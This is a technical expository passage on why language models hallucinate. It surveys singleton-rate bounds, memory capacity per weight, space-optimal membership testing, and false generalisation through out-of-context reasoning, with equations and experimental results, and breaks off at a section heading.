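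### From singletons to errors

For arbitrary facts, the *Nature* article assumes that each question has a set of possible answers, one of which is right. The right answer is chosen at random, independently for each question. Each training example pairs a question with its right answer or an abstention. The singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, $N$.

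If the data never answer a question, training cannot depend on its answer, so one can imagine that chance picks the answer only after training has finished. Suppose the classifier then accepts 30% of the possible dates for some person. It rejects the right date 70% of the time and accepts a random wrong date 30% of the time, so it misclassifies 50% on average. The same is true for any other percentage. Questions that the data never answer therefore add half their missing mass to the misclassification rate. The factor of 2 in Theorem 1 turns this back into the full missing mass, which is close to the singleton rate. The resulting bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

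$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and an abstention.

Suppose the training data state a birthday 1,000 times, and 200 of those statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is 20%, so roughly 20% of birthdays drawn from the same source in future will be absent from the data. A calibrated pretrained model should therefore err on roughly 20% of birthdays, or more if it has other faults. This is only an estimate, because with 1,000 examples the third term of the bound is about 2.4, so the bound guarantees nothing. With the same singleton rate in a billion examples, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least 18.9% minus $\delta$.

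Country capitals are different because nearly all of them appear many times in the training data. Their singleton rate is about zero, so the bound does not require any errors, and in practice models rarely get capitals wrong. Kalai and colleagues expect high singleton rates for details published only once, such as dates in obituaries and remarks in town meeting notes.

The singletons indicate how many facts are missing from the training data altogether. The errors the bound predicts need not concern the singletons, since a model could memorise every one of them. The singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of distinct facts, although the article's informal summary refers to 20% of birthday facts. If 200 people's birthdays appear once and another 800 people's appear 100 times each, a fifth of the people are singletons, but the singleton rate is 200/80,200, or about 0.25%.

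More training data may not solve the problem. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections where a few items are very common and most are rare, the share of items that appear exactly once stays about the same as the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicate documents before training, which can leave a fact that had several mentions with only one.

### What calibration contributes

The last term, $\delta$, is small for a model trained to predict text, which means the model is calibrated in a weak sense. Suppose the statements in $T$ make up 70% of the training distribution but only 60% of what the model generates. Multiplying the model's probabilities for these statements by a number slightly above 1, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1, would lower the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to this multiplier has size $\delta$, here 0.1. The model can improve as long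 as the slope isn't zero, so Kalai and colleagues expect training to remove the mismatch in any model flexible enough to make this simple adjustment.

In the example with 100 people, a model could avoid errors by reciting only the 50 birthdays it has seen. But then accepted statements would make up 100% of its output and only 50% of the training distribution, so $\delta$ would be 0.5 and the bound would fall below zero. A model that always outputs "I don't know" would also avoid errors, and its $\delta$ would also be large unless the training data consist almost entirely of abstentions. Post-training can move a model in this direction. Both the 2024 paper and the preprint reproduce OpenAI's figures showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The bound therefore explains why hallucinations arise in pretraining. Kalai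 and colleagues argue that they persist through post-training because benchmark scoring rewards guessing.

Adding abstentions to the training text doesn't remove the bound either. A calibrated model abstains on a question about as often as the writers of its training text do, whether or not it has seen the answer. Someone who writes an obituary usually knows the dates, so a model that imitates obituaries will state a date.

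### Why the bound cannot be much higher

Kalai and Vempala proved the original version of the bound for text generated without any question. With 99% probability, their simplest result is

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

where $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of "monofacts", their term for singletons, and $n$ is the number of training documents. Their miscalibration term compares the probabilities of whole pieces of information instead of tokens, because the same fact can be written in many ways. The third term is tiny for the sandwich sentence, which has vastly more false versions than true ones. For birthdays it is 300/364, or 0.82, so the original bound is nearly useless there. In the newer theorem the equivalent term is 2/364, or about 0.005.

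They also describe an algorithm that comes close to the bound. It memorises every fact in the training data. With probability $\widehat{MF}$, it then outputs a random statement that did not appear in the data, and otherwise it outputs a random memorised fact. Its hallucination rate cannot exceed $\widehat{MF}$, because only the unseen statements can be false. It is also almost perfectly calibrated, since $\widehat{MF}$ is close to the true missing mass. With a million documents, its miscalibration is below 0.01 with 99% probability.

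This algorithm would be useless as a language model, but it proves that a calibrated model need not hallucinate much more often than the singleton rate. The supplement to the *Nature* article gives a similar algorithm for questions. In the example with a billion birthday statements, Kalai and colleagues thus have a lower bound of 18.9% on the error rate and a calibrated algorithm that errs at most about 20% of the time. Real models can err much more often, since they may also forget or confuse facts.

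### A test with films and invented biographies

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether hallucination rises with the singleton rate in trained models. They began with bigram models, which predict each entry in a list from the one before it. The training data were 10,000 statements drawn from a film database, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by controlling how often facts were repeated. Each model then generated 10,000 statements, and Miao and Kearns measured the share that were false.

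This share rose almost in a straight line, from about 0% when there were no singletons to about 50% when every fact was a singleton. If the models had been perfectly calibrated, the bound would have required nearly 100% in the second case. The lower figure is possible because miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate. The bound is a theorem, so the experiment could not have refuted it where its assumptions hold. The models could still have hallucinated at a high rate whatever the share of singletons, but they did not.

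Miao and Kearns then kept the singleton rate fixed and deliberately miscalibrated the models by counting some training statements twice. Doing this for 312 of 5,000 statements, about 6%, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. The effect was greatest when singletons were common, and it disappeared when nearly all the statements were counted twice, because this restored the original proportions. They think the repetition shifts probability from uncertain statements to well-learned facts.

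In their second set of experiments, the researchers fine-tuned four small, older language models on 10,000 invented biographies. Again, the models hallucinated less when fewer biographies were singletons. With a singleton rate of about 28%, the researchers repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training. In the smallest model, T5-Small, this lowered the hallucination rate by about 40%. Its accuracy at completing facts stayed at roughly the level it had reached before the repetition began, although it would have kept improving without the repetition.

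Late repetition also helped T5-Large, but it made both GPT-2 models hallucinate more, whereas early repetition made them hallucinate 8–10% less. These results don't contradict the theorem, which says only that miscalibration makes a lower rate possible. A model that becomes overconfident about falsehoods is also miscalibrated. But the results show that miscalibration alone is a poor guide for developers. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may produce the repeated facts too often, and that heavy repetition could harm its ability to learn general rules such as arithmetic.

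The evidence linking singletons to hallucination is therefore good in small models with controlled data. It is not fully independent, because Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal. None of these experiments measured the singleton rate in the pretraining data of a large commercial model, and Vempala described the work by Kalai and colleagues as "entirely theoretical" in a talk about it.

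### Facts that are partly predictable

Few facts are as arbitrary as the theory assumes. A person's name is some evidence of their home country, and a job title is some evidence of their degree. Suppose 20% of questions concern people who are missing from the training data, but a model can correctly guess the home country of 40% of them from their names. Its error rate on all questions could then be as low as 12%, below the 20% that the bound would suggest. The theorem does not apply here because the right answers are not evenly spread over the possible ones.

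Kalai and Vempala allow for some predictability through a number $r$, which compares the most likely unseen statement with the average one and multiplies the third term of their bound. If there are a million possible hallucinations for every fact, this term is 0.0003 when $r = 1$ but 0.3 when $r = 1{,}000$. A person who eats the same lunch every day would make $r$ very large, and they accept that models might hallucinate less about such people. They also acknowledge that real facts overlap, since a report of one lunch implies that the person has been to that restaurant. Their model assumes one fact per document, and errors might be less likely than it suggests when a document contains several related facts.

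The newer theorem also depends on independence between questions, and it assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training data mention them. The error rate could be far higher than the singleton rate if users ask more often about obscure people, and far lower if they ask mostly about celebrities.

### Errors drawn evenly from all falsehoods

The sorting test in Theorem 1 includes every plausible falsehood equally often, but models make some mistakes more often than others. A model is more likely to name the wrong prize for a novelist than to credit her with an invention picked at random from a million. The proof still holds for any model, but this difference means that $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is not the error rate of a model checking its own answers. The classifier only compares the probability of a statement with a fixed threshold, and a model might have better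 ways to detect its own falsehoods.

The result also depends on which falsehoods count as plausible, because their number sets the threshold and appears in $|V|/|E|$. A yes-or-no question has one wrong answer and two valid responses, the right answer and abstention. The version of the theorem for questions therefore subtracts 2 from the bound, so it never guarantees any errors. Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions without abstention, which has no calibration term. With two options, it shows that the error rate is at least the lowest misclassification rate that any model of that type could achieve. The 50% in the trigram example comes from this theorem.

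### Facts that appear many times and still go wrong

A singleton rate of zero does not guarantee accuracy. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so an article's title usually appears on several web pages and in other articles' reference lists. By the singleton argument, models should make few mistakes about publications, but invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. A similar problem arises with "PGGB", the name of published genomics software, because its meaning probably appears in more than one place in a large collection of web text.

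Kalai and colleagues list several causes of errors that are unrelated to singletons. A model can copy a falsehood from its training data, receive a question unlike anything in that data, or be asked to solve a problem that is too hard to compute, such as breaking a code. For references, they suspect that a neural network is a less reliable store than a database of titles. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the network may lack capacity. It can have far more weights than there are articles, but the same weights must also store everything else the model has learned. One remedy they point out is to let the model consult a database when it writes, even one that contains only facts from the training data. In such cases, the fact was available during training, but the model failed to store or retrieve it.

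## The view that memory runs short

Models sometimes get facts wrong that their training data stated. One explanation is that a network has a fixed number of weights, each of which can hold only a little information. If the training data contain more information than the weights can hold, the network has to compress them and lose some detail. On this view, a model could hallucinate even if its training data stated every fact and contained no falsehoods, whereas the singleton argument predicts no errors in that case.

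### How much a weight can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the capacity of language models using invented people. They gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender, and trained models from scratch on short biographies containing these details. Because the details were random, their information content can be calculated exactly. There are 263 possible employers, so an employer takes $\log_2 263$, or about 8 bits. All six details take 47.6 bits per person.

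The loss on these details shows how much of this a model has stored. If a model gives the right employer a probability of $p$, it has stored

$$\log_2 263 - \log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

bits about that employer. This is all 8 bits if the model is certain and none if it spreads its probability evenly over the 263 employers. Allen-Zhu and Li added up the bits for all the names and details and divided by the number of weights. The best models reached about 2 bits per weight, and none exceeded 2.3. The ratio was the same for models with 1 million to 500 million weights, but reaching it took 1,000 exposures to each fact. With 100 exposures, it fell to about 1 bit.

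Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random text instead. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits of information and no patterns to learn. They measured how many of these bits each trained model had stored. As they enlarged the dataset, this number rose and then levelled off, and they took the plateau as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at 25.1 million bits, enough for about 36,000 sequences. Across models, the capacity was about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

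The two figures differ partly because the studies counted different things. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only names and personal details, although their models also had to learn the surrounding sentences. Morris and colleagues counted every token. The amount of training also differed greatly. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps on batches of 2,048 sequences, so a model with 36,000 sequences to learn was trained on each one more than 50,000 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) later followed their approach with random labels and its own family of models, and found only about 0.8 bits per weight. In each study capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights, but the ratio evidently depends on the set-up.

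Morris and colleagues give a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens as a typical modern case. Such a model can store 16 billion bits at 2 bits per weight, or nearly 29 billion at 3.6 bits. That is only one or two bits per thousand training tokens, so the model cannot memorise its training text word for word. This shortage may help it to generalise. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, performance on new text began to improve once the dataset exceeded the model's capacity, which is also where they found double descent. One theory they mention is that a model has to share information between examples when it cannot store each one separately.

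It is less clear that such a model lacks room for facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit. But a model may use much of its capacity for other things. In one experiment, only an eighth of the training tokens came from useful biographies and the rest was junk. When the model saw each useful biography 100 times, the junk cut its capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. In the 8-billion-weight example, capacity would fall from 8 billion bits to 400 million, or from the biographies of about 168 million people to those of 8 million. When the researchers put a special token in front of every useful biography, the loss shrank to a factor of 2. The token added no weights, so much of the shortage came from how training had used the available memory.

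### Telling facts from non-facts

Limited memory explains why a model forgets, but not why it invents something instead of answering "I don't know". Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, offer an explanation based on membership testing, the problem of deciding whether an item is on a list without storing the whole list. Computer scientists have long used a compact data structure called a Bloom filter for this. It accepts every item on the list, but also a small share of items that are not on it.

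In their model, the list contains $n$ facts picked at random from a much larger set of plausible claims. The model has seen all $n$ in training, and every other claim counts as false. For each claim it outputs a score between 0 and 1, its confidence that the claim is true. Let $\mu_K$ be the distribution of scores on facts and $\mu_N$ the distribution on non-facts. When facts are a vanishingly small share of all claims, the theorem gives the least memory per fact as the minimum of

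$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N) = \sum_x \mu_K(x)\,\log_2 \frac{\mu_K(x)}{\mu_N(x)}$$

over all score distributions that keep the average errors within chosen limits. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is large when facts receive scores that non-facts rarely receive. Telling the two apart more reliably therefore takes more memory.

The theorem allows many ways of measuring error. The error of a score can't be negative, and it must be zero for a fact scored 1 and a non-fact scored 0. At least one score must have a finite error for both facts and non-facts, and the errors must satisfy a mild continuity condition. For their main result, Guo and Li use logarithmic error, which resembles the training loss of a language model. A score of $x$ has an error of $-\ln x$ on a fact and $-\ln(1-x)$ on a non-fact, so a score of 0.9 has an error of 0.11 on a fact and 2.3 on a non-fact.

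With these costs, the best strategy gives every fact the same high score. It scores most non-facts 0, but gives a share $q$ of them exactly the same high score as the facts. The memory per fact is then

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{q}$$

Only scores that facts receive contribute to the sum above. If no fact has a score of 0.5, moving a non-fact from 0.5 to 0 lowers the error without using any more memory. The best strategy therefore never gives a non-fact an intermediate score. Lowering the score of a non-fact that looks like a fact would also reduce the error, but it would make $q$ smaller and so require more memory. Guo and Li also prove that giving different facts different scores does not help.

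With 2 bits of memory per fact, a quarter of all non-facts look like facts. With 10 bits the share falls to 1 in 1,024, but if there are a million plausible falsehoods for every fact, nearly 1,000 falsehoods look like facts for every real one. Rejecting claims below some score does not help, because any cut-off that removes these falsehoods also removes all the facts.

The conclusion that hallucinating is better than forgetting depends on the logarithmic penalties, which grow without limit as the score of a fact approaches 0. Guo and Li also analyse simple yes-or-no decisions, where the only limits are on the share of facts rejected and the share of non-facts accepted. In this setting, a model can hallucinate far less with the same memory if it rejects more facts. With 2 bits per fact, for example, it can accept every fact and 25% of non-facts, or reject half the facts and accept only 1.6%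 of non-facts. It cannot avoid hallucination entirely while still accepting some facts, because the memory this requires grows without limit as the number of plausible claims increases.

Guo and Li tested the prediction by training small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to accept 15,145 random strings of 15 letters (the "facts") and reject all others (the "non-facts"). The models gave some non-facts the same high scores as facts. Judging by its scores, the model with one weight per string used only about 12% more memory than the theoretical minimum. When the researchers put more emphasis on recognising facts, the models accepted many more non-facts. They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned an existing language model on 10,000 random ID numbers or real book numbers.

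These models trained on claims labelled true or false, while ordinary pretraining text has no such labels. The lower limit on memory holds however a model learns, but the experiments don't show that pretraining leads to the same best strategy.

### Rules and facts share one budget

Real training data also contain patterns, which a model must store in the same weights. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds rules to the membership-testing model. For example, if Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, a rule about family relations implies that Carol is Alice's grandmother. The first two facts are atomic, meaning the model has to store them. It can derive the third, even if that fact never appeared in training.

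They prove that the information a trained model $W$ retains about its training set $S$ has exactly three parts:

$$I(W;S) = \underbrace{I(W;\Theta)}_{\text{rules}} + \underbrace{I(W;B\mid\Theta)}_{\text{atomic facts}} + \underbrace{I(W;K\mid\tilde Z)}_{\text{record of the training sample}}$$

Here $\Theta$ stands for the rules, $B$ for the true atomic facts and $\tilde Z$ for all the facts in this world, while $K$ records which of them were in the training set. The last part does not help answer questions, because it concerns only which facts the model was trained on.

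If the total is at most $C$ bits and the model accepts all $n_1$ atomic facts, the share $\beta$ of false atomic claims that it also accepts satisfies

$$\beta \ge 2^{-(C - C_{\text{rule}} - C_{\text{gen}})/n_1}$$

when true claims are very rare among all the plausible ones. $C_{\text{rule}}$ is the least information needed to recover the rules with a given reliability. $C_{\text{gen}}$ is the least amount of the third part that is consistent with the generalisation gap, the difference between the model's average error on its training examples and on new ones.

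Suppose a model has 100,000 bits of memory and 10,000 atomic facts to store. If it uses 60,000 bits for rules and 10,000 to record its training sample, it has 3 bits left per fact, so it accepts at least an eighth of the false atomic claims. If the generalisation gap disappears and frees the 10,000 bits used for the sample, the model has 4 bits per fact and still accepts at least a sixteenth. A small gap therefore doesn't ensure that a model can tell facts from non-facts. Learning the rules perfectly doesn't ensure it either, because atomic facts, such as who Alice's father is, don't follow from the rules.

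Keeping the gap small and telling facts from non-facts require opposite behaviour from a model. The gap is small when a model's errors on training examples resemble its errors on new examples. But in a world of random facts, the training set contains exactly the true claims, and every other claim is false. If the model treats new claims like the ones it has seen, it is confident about falsehoods. Xu and colleagues call this an "unwanted generalization" of factual confidence from facts to non-facts. The same tendency is useful when a new claim follows from a rule, as the one about Alice's grandmother does.

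They tested the trade-off on small transformers that predicted the last item in triples such as "Alice, father, Bob". The training data contained every atomic fact. They set the cut-off low enough to accept every true claim and counted the false atomic claims that also passed. When they raised the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 without changing the number of training facts, models of the same size generally accepted more false claims. Larger models accepted fewer, and the largest accepted none.

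This agrees with the theory, but competition for memory may not be the whole cause. The cut-off had to be low enough to admit every true claim, including those the model could only derive. With more rules and the same number of examples, the model has fewer examples of each rule to learn from. A few badly learned derivations could then lower the cut-off and let in more falsehoods, even if the model stored the atomic facts just as well. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the three kinds of information directly.

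### How facts enter the weights and how fine-tuning damages them

The theorems describe what a given amount of memory allows, but not how training fills it. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed this process in a transformer with 44 million weights, using invented biographies like those of Allen-Zhu and Li. They tested it on sentence patterns that it had not seen used for the person in question, so it could not succeed by repeating memorised sentences. Learning had three phases:

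1. The model quickly learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace is.
2. Its loss then stayed flat, at the level of an ideal model that knows these statistics but nothing about any individual. This plateau lasted almost in proportion to the number of people.
3. Finally, it began to learn which details belong to which person.

During the plateau, the network was gradually learning to use the person's name through attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens influence a prediction. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared, which confirmed that this learning matters. The plateau was also shorter when a few people appeared much more often than the rest, but the network then took longer to learn about the rare people. Changing the mix of people during training gave better results than any fixed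 mix.

As soon as the model learned details about individuals, it also began to hallucinate, making overconfident predictions about people who were not in its training data. At that point it had stored very little, so its weights were unlikely to be full. This suggests that adding weights won't prevent every hallucination of this kind. The finding does not contradict Guo and Li, whose theorem concerns the information that a model has stored about the facts, not the maximum it could store.

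Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on new people. The model learned the new facts poorly, and the training quickly corrupted the old ones. The damage was in the feed-forward layers, which work like a lookup table from names to details. Fine-tuning can make a model wrong about people it used to get right, even though their details appeared many times in pretraining.

### Model size and common facts

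If memory is the problem, larger models should hallucinate less when the data and training stay the same. Small experiments support this. Guo and Li describe work by Pan and colleagues (2025), who trained models on 400,000 invented profiles. When asked about people who appeared only four times, their largest model (about 253 million weights) was right about 40% of the time, while a model with 7.2 million weights hallucinated almost every answer.

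The evidence from real models concerns knowledge more than hallucination. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, on 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of weights, which accounted for 91% of the variation. Newer models did not score significantly higher than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved rapidly on reasoning tests. One would expect this if facts need a certain amount of space in the weights, which better training methods cannot reduce.

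However, Li's score treats a wrong answer and an abstention the same, so it doesn't show whether hallucination rates on benchmarks fall with model size. A larger model could know more and still invent an answer to every question it can't answer. The choice of questions also favours the trend, because Li dropped any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right.

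The view is much less convincing for common facts. Storing a frequent fact lowers the training loss more than storing a rare one that takes the same number of bits, so a model short of memory should keep the frequent facts and lose the rare ones. Li gives a fitting example from the USTC Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024 GPT-4o correctly stated that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. Lack of memory explains the reversal curse poorly, because training on facts in both orders almost removed the curse in artificial tests. It also doesn't explain why models choose wrongly after answering the relevant factual questions correctly.

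### A measurement that could separate the views

A useful test would compare how much a model has stored about each fact with whether it answers correctly. Researchers could train models of several sizes on the same text, showing them each fact a known number of times. They could then estimate the bits stored about each fact from the probability the model gives the right answer, as Allen-Zhu and Li did, using whichever of many wordings gives the highest estimate. Many wordings are needed because a stored fact could look missing when tested with only one.

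If memory is the problem, wrong answers should occur mainly on facts with few stored bits and become rarer as models grow. The theorems also imply that if a model accepts every fact and uses its memory as well as possible, each additional bit per fact should halve the share of falsehoods it accepts. If the problem is that some facts were never stated in the training data, the errors should concern those facts and persist in larger models. Frequent errors on fully stored facts would suggest that models fail to use what they have stored.

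## The view that one way of associating facts produces both

Fine-tuning a language model on new facts can lead it to correctly infer things that its training never stated, but can also make it give false answers to questions it used to get right. Some researchers think both effects come from a single process, in which the model links facts that occur together whether or not one follows from the other, and that a hallucination can therefore be a false generalisation.

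### Learning new facts can damage old ones

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured the harm in Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the model each question many times, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of questions and answers with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

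The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped early, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and they did little harm. After 50 passes through the data it had learned them all, and its test accuracy had dropped. When every training example was unknown, accuracy was 37.5% with early stopping and 25.8% after 50 passes. On the test questions that the model had answered most reliably before fine-tuning, the same comparison showed a drop from 95.6% to 55.8%. The training included no examples of abstaining, so when the model stopped giving a right answer, it generally gave a false one instead.

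A straight line fitted the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. Learning unknown facts that make up a tenth of the set is therefore associated with a drop of about 0.8 percentage points.

In 2024, Feng and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on a fact such as "Alice lives in Paris" can infer that Alice speaks French. This is called out-of-context reasoning, in which the model draws an implication from a fact it learned in training. The prompt can ask what language Alice speaks without mentioning that she lives in Paris or that people there speak French.

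### The same inference, true or false

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, propose that out-of-context reasoning causes both generalisation and hallucination. Their experiment used 100 invented people in five groups of 20. Everyone in a group shared a fact and an implication, such as living in Paris and speaking French. The training data stated the fact for all 20 people but the implication for only four. The researchers tested whether the model would extend the implication to the other 16.

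The experiments used five pairings. One matched cities with the languages people speak there, and another shuffled the languages, so that Paris was paired with Mandarin. The other three were arbitrary: country of birth with programming language (Daniel Gray was born in Brazil and codes in Assembly), profession with a disliked colour, and sport with music.

To score a model, Huang and colleagues ranked ten candidate answers (the five facts and five implications) from most to least probable according to the model. They recorded the rank of the answer that the pairing implied, counting from zero, and averaged it over the people tested. A mean rank of 0 means this answer always came first. Random ordering would give 4.5. A model that had learned only that the answer should be a language would put the five languages first in random order, for a mean rank of 2.

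| Model | City–language, true | City–language, shuffled | Country–programming language | Profession–colour | Sport–music |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

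For the four false pairings, 17 of the 20 mean ranks are below 2, so the models had usually learned, at least partly, which implication went with which fact. Gemma made the false inference about programming languages almost as reliably as the true one about spoken languages. But Qwen ranked the shuffled languages no better than chance, and several other mean ranks are only slightly below 2.

The models also made false inferences about real people. Huang and colleagues took 500 names from PopQA, a set of factual questions, randomly paired ten birthplaces with ten sports, and stated the sport for half of the people. For the other half, the sport paired with the person's birthplace had a mean rank among 20 candidates of between 0.68 (Gemma) and 3.30 (Qwen), where 0 is the top rank. A model that ranked the ten sports above the other candidates, but in random order, would average 4.5.

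These numbers probably overstate how strong the effect would be in ordinary fine-tuning. The results were sensitive to the learning rate (the size of the training steps), and Huang and colleagues reported whichever of six rates gave the lowest test rank for each model and pairing. A model also may not assert the answer it ranks first among ten candidates. That answer can still have a low probability, and a model free to write anything might hedge or abstain.

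The comparison with the true pairing is also confounded, because the models had probably learned from pretraining that Parisians speak French, which Huang and colleagues suggest explains the better results. For the arbitrary pairings, the inference was not unreasonable given the data, since in each group, all four people whose programming language the model saw used the same one. The inference counts as a hallucination because people know that birthplace doesn't determine programming language, but nothing in the fine-tuning data indicates that it doesn't.

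### Why gradient descent fills in the missing fact

To explain these inferences, Huang and colleagues studied a transformer with a single layer and no feed-forward part. Its attention uses two matrices: a value matrix, which extracts information from earlier tokens, and an output matrix, which turns that information into scores for the possible answers. Only their product $W$ affects the output. If the network gives equal attention to the person $s$ and the relation $r$ (such as "speaks"), the score for answer $a$ is

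$$W(a,s) + W(a,r)$$

One can train the two matrices separately or merge them into a single matrix before training. With a large enough inner dimension, both versions can compute the same functions. Huang and colleagues trained both versions on facts about 80 people in 20 groups of four, and stated the implication for only one person in each group. Both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the version with separate matrices could infer the implication for the other 60 people.

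The difference comes from the implicit bias of gradient descent. With a merged matrix, gradient descent favours the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries. With separate matrices $A$ and $B$, it favours a small sum of squares in the two together, which amounts to a small nuclear norm of their product:

$$\|W\|_* = \min_{AB^\top = W} \tfrac12\left(\|A\|^2 + \|B\|^2\right)$$

Here $\|A\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $A$. The nuclear norm is also the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches space along its main directions. If all the rows are multiples of one row, only one singular value is above zero. A matrix with a small nuclear norm therefore tends to have rows that resemble one another.

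A two-by-two example shows how this fills in an association. Let the rows stand for Alice and Raul, and the columns for living in Paris and speaking French. Training has stated both facts about Alice but only Raul's city, so his language is an unknown number $x$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & x \end{pmatrix}$$

The squares of the two singular values add up to $3 + x^2$, and their product is $|x-1|$. The nuclear norm is therefore

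$$\sqrt{3 + x^2 + 2|x-1|}$$

The nuclear norm is about 2.24 at $x = 0$ and reaches its minimum of 2 at $x = 1$. Minimising it makes Raul's row identical to Alice's, so the network predicts that he speaks French. The sum of squares is $3 + x^2$, which is smallest at $x = 0$, so minimising the sum of squares leaves his language blank. The calculation is the same if the columns stand for being born in Brazil and coding in Assembly.

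The theorem is about margins, meaning how far the score of the right answer exceeds that of any wrong one. Suppose training makes every margin at least 1, and the training data state the implication for $m_1$ people in each group and omit it for $m_2$. With fixed attention and some regularity conditions, the separate matrices then give the omitted implications a margin of at least

$$\min\left(\sqrt{m_1/m_2},\ 1\right)$$

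This is 0.5 for the four and 16 people in the language-model experiment, and it stays above zero even if only one person in a group has the implication. The merged matrix gives a margin of exactly zero over the other implications. Huang and colleagues proved that the merged matrix still can't tell the implications apart when the attention is trained too, at least when training starts from a symmetrical point. With 20 implications, it gives the right one a probability of at most 5%.

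The theorem explains how a few examples can be enough to produce both true and false inferences. Ordinary transformers keep the two matrices separate, so they should have the same bias. But they also have many layers and feed-forward parts that store facts, and nobody has extended the proof to these models.

### Links that pretraining leaves behind

Pretraining has already linked many facts before fine-tuning begins. Peng, An and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, looked for such links in the Llama 3 models. They gave a model thousands of prompts of the form "X lives in the city of" and "X lives in the country of", with arbitrary words for X. A single linear formula predicted the model's scores for countries from its scores for cities, with a correlation of 0.89 in the 3-billion-weight model.

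When they fine-tuned that model on a person's city, it also learned the right country in 53.7% of cases, compared with 0.78% by chance. The formula also helped explain the errors. For Indianapolis, it gave India a weight of 0.15 and the USA −0.05, probably because the names "Indianapolis" and "India" look alike. A model that learned that a person lived in Indianapolis then placed the person in India. In arithmetic, the scores for "X+1=" and "X+2=" were strongly correlated, but the formula mostly linked each number to itself. A model taught that X+1 was 5 therefore tended to give 5 for X+2 as well, and none of its inferences were right.

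Peng and colleagues trace these links to the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. They kept Llama's word representations but replaced the rest of the network with one small layer, and trained it on pairs of cities and countries. After training on true pairs, it inferred the country in 97.66% of new cases, but in only 22.66% when they swapped the countries. False pairings were much harder to learn in this experiment, whereas the models that Huang and colleagues tested often learned them from four examples.

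Some of the facts a model knows also support inferences better than others. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) calls a fact "inert" if the model can recall it but doesn't use it to generalise in a given task. In one test, researchers trained a model to answer "crab" for Paris and checked whether it also answered "crab" for Munich. Such generalisation depended less on how well the model could recall the relevant facts than on whether they could be extracted from its internal numbers with a linear formula before fine-tuning.

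Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, found signs of the same process in ordinary text. They measured the association between some words $s$ in a prompt and some words $o$ in the answer as

$$\Psi(o,s) = \log \frac{P(o \mid s)}{P(o)}$$

If the associations act independently, their effects combine. For example, if one phrase makes a name ten times as likely and another makes it half as likely, together they make it five times as likely. The language model OLMo-7B was asked to name a successful singer born in New York. It was more likely to answer Elton John when the prompt included a sentence saying that the singer never watched *The Lion King*. Elton John wrote songs for that film but was not born in New York.

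Sun and colleagues then searched for the words that triggered known hallucinations. OLMo's training data are public, so they could count how often the false answer appeared in documents containing the trigger. This frequency correlated at 0.72 with how often the trigger reproduced the hallucination in new prompts. The result matters for this view because it links false answers to real pretraining text, not to pairings that researchers invented.

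### When frequent facts overshadow rare ones

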